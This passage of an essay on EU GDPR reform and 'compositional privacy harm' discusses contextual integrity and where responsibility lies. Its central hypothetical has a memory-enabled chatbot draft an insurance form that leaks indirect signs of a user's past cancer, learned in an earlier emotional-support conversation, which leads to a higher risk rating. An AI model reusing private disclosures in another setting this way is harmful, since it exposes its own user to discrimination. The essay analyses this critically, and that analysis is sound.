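None of this is law yet. As of late October, the European Parliament still had to settle its position before it could negotiate with the member states. Its members had tabled more than 1,000 amendments on the GDPR and online tracking, some of which would strengthen privacy and others weaken it, according to noyb's *Ranking* (2026).

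The reform could also make it harder to find out what companies have inferred. Turki reports in netzpolitik.org's *Digitaler Omnibus* (2026) that a European Trade Union Institute study concludes the Commission's proposal would weaken employees' data rights. Uber drivers have used their right of access to defend their labour rights.

### Harm from a chain of lawful acts

Even a broad definition of personal data may not help if every organisation follows the rules and someone still suffers harm. KC and colleagues call this compositional privacy harm and set three conditions:

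1. Every step is lawful by itself.
2. Every step is necessary, so removing or changing any one of them would have prevented the harm.
3. The whole chain carries information out of the setting where the person shared it, against the norms of that setting or a law protecting the information, and this has a real effect on the person.

The third condition draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity, which holds that privacy depends on whether information flows in a way that suits its setting, rather than on whether it stays secret. For example, a patient expects a doctor to know about an illness but not to tell the patient's employer.

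In their main example, a cancer survivor has a legal right not to declare the old diagnosis to insurers. The survivor tells a chatbot, with its memory switched on, about a fear of relapse. Later, the same chatbot helps with an insurance questionnaire. Its draft never mentions cancer, but it refers to regular hospital follow-ups and a "health-related" career break. The survivor submits the answers, and the insurer's software assigns a higher risk. The chatbot company and the insurer never exchange data, and a complaint about the decision leads back to the survivor's own answers.

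Some of these steps may be unlawful. The chatbot's stated purpose of "personalised assistance", which KC and colleagues argue covers using the notes, may be too vague. The GDPR requires specific purposes, and European regulators have long considered phrases such as "improving users' experience" too vague. The insurer may also break the law if the survivor's right covers indirect signs of the diagnosis. KC and colleagues reply that nobody would discover this without reconstructing the chain, which is a good reason to examine whole chains but doesn't show that every step was lawful.

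The second condition causes a different problem. The hospital worker's choir appears in her text, her voice message and an old photo. An observer could learn about it from any of the three, so none is necessary, and the definition would exclude harm that came from all of them together. The definition fits synergistic clues well but not redundant ones. It would avoid this problem if it required only that the whole set of steps caused the harm.

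A simpler view is that whoever makes the final harmful use is responsible. If a former partner finds the hospital worker's address from her posts and threatens her at the door, he is to blame, not the choir that published a group photo. This view blames the person who knows what they are doing and lets everyone else post photos without predicting every misuse. Because the threat is a crime, the case fails the first of the three conditions, so the compositional argument doesn't conflict with the simpler view here.

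The simpler view fits the insurance example much less well. The insurer's software has no data on where the answers came from, and the last person to pass on the information is the survivor. Blaming the final user would mean blaming either a company that may not have known the source or the person who was harmed.

KC and colleagues propose assigning responsibility according to each party's role in moving the information into the new setting. This approach is more useful if it also considers what each party could foresee and prevent, because the survivor's first conversation was a necessary step too. The chatbot company could foresee that people would use its product for both emotional support and official forms. It could have kept notes from the emotional support conversation out of the form, or asked before using them. The choir could have asked its singers before printing their names, but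 it could not have known that one of them had also posted a photo of a cake.
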